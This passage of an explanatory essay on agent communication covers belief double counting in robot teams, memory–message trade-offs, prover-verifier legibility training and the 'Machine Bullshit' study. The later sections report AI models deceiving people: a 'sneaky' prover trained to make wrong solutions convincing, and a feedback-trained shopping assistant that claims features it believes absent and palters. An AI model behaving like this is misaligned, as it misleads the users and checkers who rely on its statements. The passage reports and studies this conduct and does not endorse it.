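| Exchanges | Each agent's probability |
|---|---|
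| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 4 | 99.8% |

Double counting can also outweigh what an agent sees for itself. In another simulation, four agents started with a strong but false belief about where the object was. All of them eventually visited the place and saw nothing there, yet they couldn't rule that place out. If each agent starts at 99%, for example, finding nothing divides its odds that the object is there by 4, but adding the beliefs of three equally confident teammates multiplies those odds by almost a million.

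Çatal and colleagues' remedy is for agents to share only their new evidence. In the example, an agent at 60% whose sensor detects the object should raise its own estimate to 86%, but tell its partner only that the odds have gone up by a factor of 4. When the researchers repeated both simulations with this rule, the echo chamber disappeared and the four agents stopped ignoring what they saw.

Sharing evidence instead of beliefs made less difference to the search itself. Over all combinations of starting positions and object locations, the two methods led agents to the object about equally often, and both did better than not communicating. So double counting seems to matter most when a team starts out with a shared mistake. Sharing evidence also doesn't prevent double counting when two agents have seen the same thing, as when two doctors read the same scan and add up their impressions.

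The doctor in the previous section made a similar mistake when she treated her own slanted note as a second observation. An agent can avoid this error by storing two numbers instead of one, its present belief and its belief after the last exchange. The difference between their log odds is its new evidence, so it doesn't need to keep its whole history.

Jian is designing robot teams in which each robot treats messages as uncertain evidence instead of simply adopting them. In *Where Do You Mean?* (Jian, 2026), an overhead robot can see an object but can't pick it up, while a robot on the ground can pick it up but may not see it. They aren't allowed to exchange maps or coordinates, so the first robot has to say something like "left of the red tree", and the second has to work out what that means from where it is standing. A robot chooses what to say by estimating how much each message would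 improve its partner's next decision. This setup would directly test whether agents with different private descriptions of a scene can translate between them, but Jian's full-scale experiments are still under way.

### Trading memory for messages

Agents that remember more may need to communicate less. *Memory Is Communication* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, August 2026) defines this trade-off precisely for a fixed task, a fixed decision rule, and a fixed set of records and observations that the agents may use. A pair of budgets, *b*ₘ bits of memory and *b*꜀ bits of messages per decision, is achievable if some encoding of the information stays within both budgets and keeps the expected loss at or below a chosen limit ε. The *remembering–signalling frontier* is the set of achievable pairs where neither budget can shrink unless the other grows or the expected loss exceeds ε.

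For example, suppose a doctor must guess each morning which of four beds holds the patient who most needs him, and learns the correct answer each evening. There is a 95% chance that it is the same bed as the day before. Otherwise, all four beds are equally likely. If he is allowed to be wrong up to 5% of the time, he can use two bits of memory to store yesterday's bed and guess it again without any message, which will be wrong 3.75% of the time. Or he can remember nothing and have a colleague send him a two-bit message saying which bed it is today.

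If the chance of a repeat is only 50%, memory alone isn't enough, since he would be wrong 37.5% of the time. But memory still shortens messages, because his colleague can send one bit for "same as yesterday" and two or three bits for the other beds, which averages about 1.6 bits instead of 2. Using his memory this way saves effort overall only if sending a bit takes more than about five times as much effort as remembering one. So how much an agent should remember depends on what others can tell it and how predictable the world is.

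The calculation assumes that the doctor makes perfect use of what he remembers. Talebirad and colleagues predict that for a real agent, the saving in messages depends on how much its memory improves its decisions. To look for early signs of this, they had pairs of Gemma 4 language models play a signalling game. The sender saw which of four coloured shapes was the target and sent a message of one to three letters, using only A, B and C. The receiver guessed the target, and then both learned the answer. The letters had no meaning at first. Each model kept a private notebook and a record of the last 20 rounds.

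Separate pairs played 40 rounds at each message length. The researchers recorded the shortest length at which a pair got at least 85% of the last ten rounds right, where guessing would get 25%. In one version, each target had some chance of repeating the previous one. In another, eight targets formed a hidden cycle in a fixed random order, and each round had some chance of moving to the next target in the cycle instead of jumping to a random one. Each figure below is an average over three runs.

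| How targets were chosen | Never predictable | 50% | 80% or 85% | 95% or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats, first batch | 2.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Repeats, second batch | 2.67 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Hidden cycle | 2.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 |

(The percentages are the chance of a repeat or of a step along the cycle. The higher levels were 80% and 95% for repeats, and 85% and 100% for the cycle.)

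As targets repeated more often, the messages the models needed shortened from 2.67 symbols to 1.00. The hidden cycle did not shorten them. When the targets followed it perfectly, an ideal player could have learned the order after eight rounds and needed no messages from then on. The models still needed all three symbols, even though their records held two and a half full cycles, because stored information reduces what a partner has to say only if the agent can use it.

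Talebirad and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They used only three runs per batch, one family of models and 40 rounds. They never removed the record of past rounds while letting the models keep the meanings they had worked out for the symbols, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The two versions also differed in how many different targets came up, as well as in how hard the rule was.

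That last difference could explain much of the result. With a 95% chance of a repeat, the game draws a new target only about twice in 40 rounds. The players then need names for only two or three things, so three one-letter messages are enough. A receiver who ignored the messages and always chose the previous target would also usually have passed the test. The runs are consistent with memory being able to replace messages, but they don't yet show it.

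### Solving first and explaining second

Language models that solve problems also have to produce answers people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers found that these two aims can conflict. They trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions became long and hard to follow. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from before the training (OpenAI, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, 2024).

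Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, called the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, to keep the solutions readable. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The researchers added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so the same tricks stopped working.

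After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's. But the prover had gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when only accuracy counted. The researchers call this loss a *legibility tax*.

This result suggests that an agent must give something up to aim at both truth and clear communication. Kirchner and colleagues noted that their measurement might overstate the loss, because the prover wrote only one text, which had to serve as both its working and its explanation. They suggested training one model to find the answer and another to turn its working into a clear justification.

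Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separated solving problems from explaining the solutions, using Llama 2, a small model from 2023. They trained a solver only to be right, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution for a small verifier. The translator earned rewards for convincing the verifier while keeping the solver's answer, and lost them if it made a wrong answer convincing. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 new problems.

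| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be right | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be right and convincing together | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. We would expect this from the theorems about estimating first and encoding second, because the translator had the complete solution. If the solver had passed on only its final answer, the translator would have had to invent an explanation.

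The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people, so the experiment doesn't show whether they were good explanations. They also note that their single model couldn't reason before it began writing its proof, which may have caused much of its loss. If so, one model with room for private working might do as well as two, though it would still be solving first and explaining second.

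In a larger study, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) examined models that nobody had trained to be legible. They collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 openly available models working on mathematics, science and law-school logic problems. They then gave two much weaker models steadily longer openings of each piece and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem correctly.

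More accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful to weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but second to last in helpfulness. There were clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the most helpful model despite tying for third in accuracy, and Magistral-Small was the least helpful despite being only average in accuracy. Reasoning length explains little of the correlation, which is still −0.37 after controlling for it.

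The correlation suggests that training for accuracy alone doesn't reliably produce reasoning that others can use. A strong model can skip a step that a weaker one needs. The correlation doesn't show that making a model's reasoning clearer would make it less accurate, because these models also differ in size, design and training.

### When statements drift away from estimates

A model might also work out the right answer and then say something else. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that disregards whether it is true. The paper studies the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In this case, the training rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

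The models acted as shopping assistants. A customer asked for a product with a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small model, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
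| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused or merely less honest, Liang and colleagues also estimated what it believed. They asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities, *p*, with its claims to customers, *y*, which count as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

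$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two. An honest model scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, only in reverse. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1.

Suppose a model gives four products probabilities of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10% of having a feature. If it claims the feature for only the first two, the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for the third, the index rises to 0.42, although its beliefs haven't changed.

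In the experiment, training raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than lost track of it. If they are right, a model's estimates can persist despite a large change in its statements. This differs from the studies of audience tuning, in which people's memories often shifted towards what they had told a trusted listener.

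The conclusion depends on treating the multiple-choice answers as the model's beliefs. Those answers are also outputs of the same trained model, and the training may just have changed them less than its other outputs. The models were small, and the training rewarded them for pleasing customers who couldn't check what they heard. The assistant gained from its listener's mistakes, whereas a doctor and her colleague want the same outcome for a patient.

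When Liang and colleagues told several models to think step by step before answering, the models used more empty rhetoric and more *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. For GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric rose by about 21 percentage points and paltering by about 12. Telling models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's increased every kind of misleading language the researchers measured. A separate reasoning stage can preserve an accurate estimate, but whether the listener hears it depends on what the speaker gains by reporting it.
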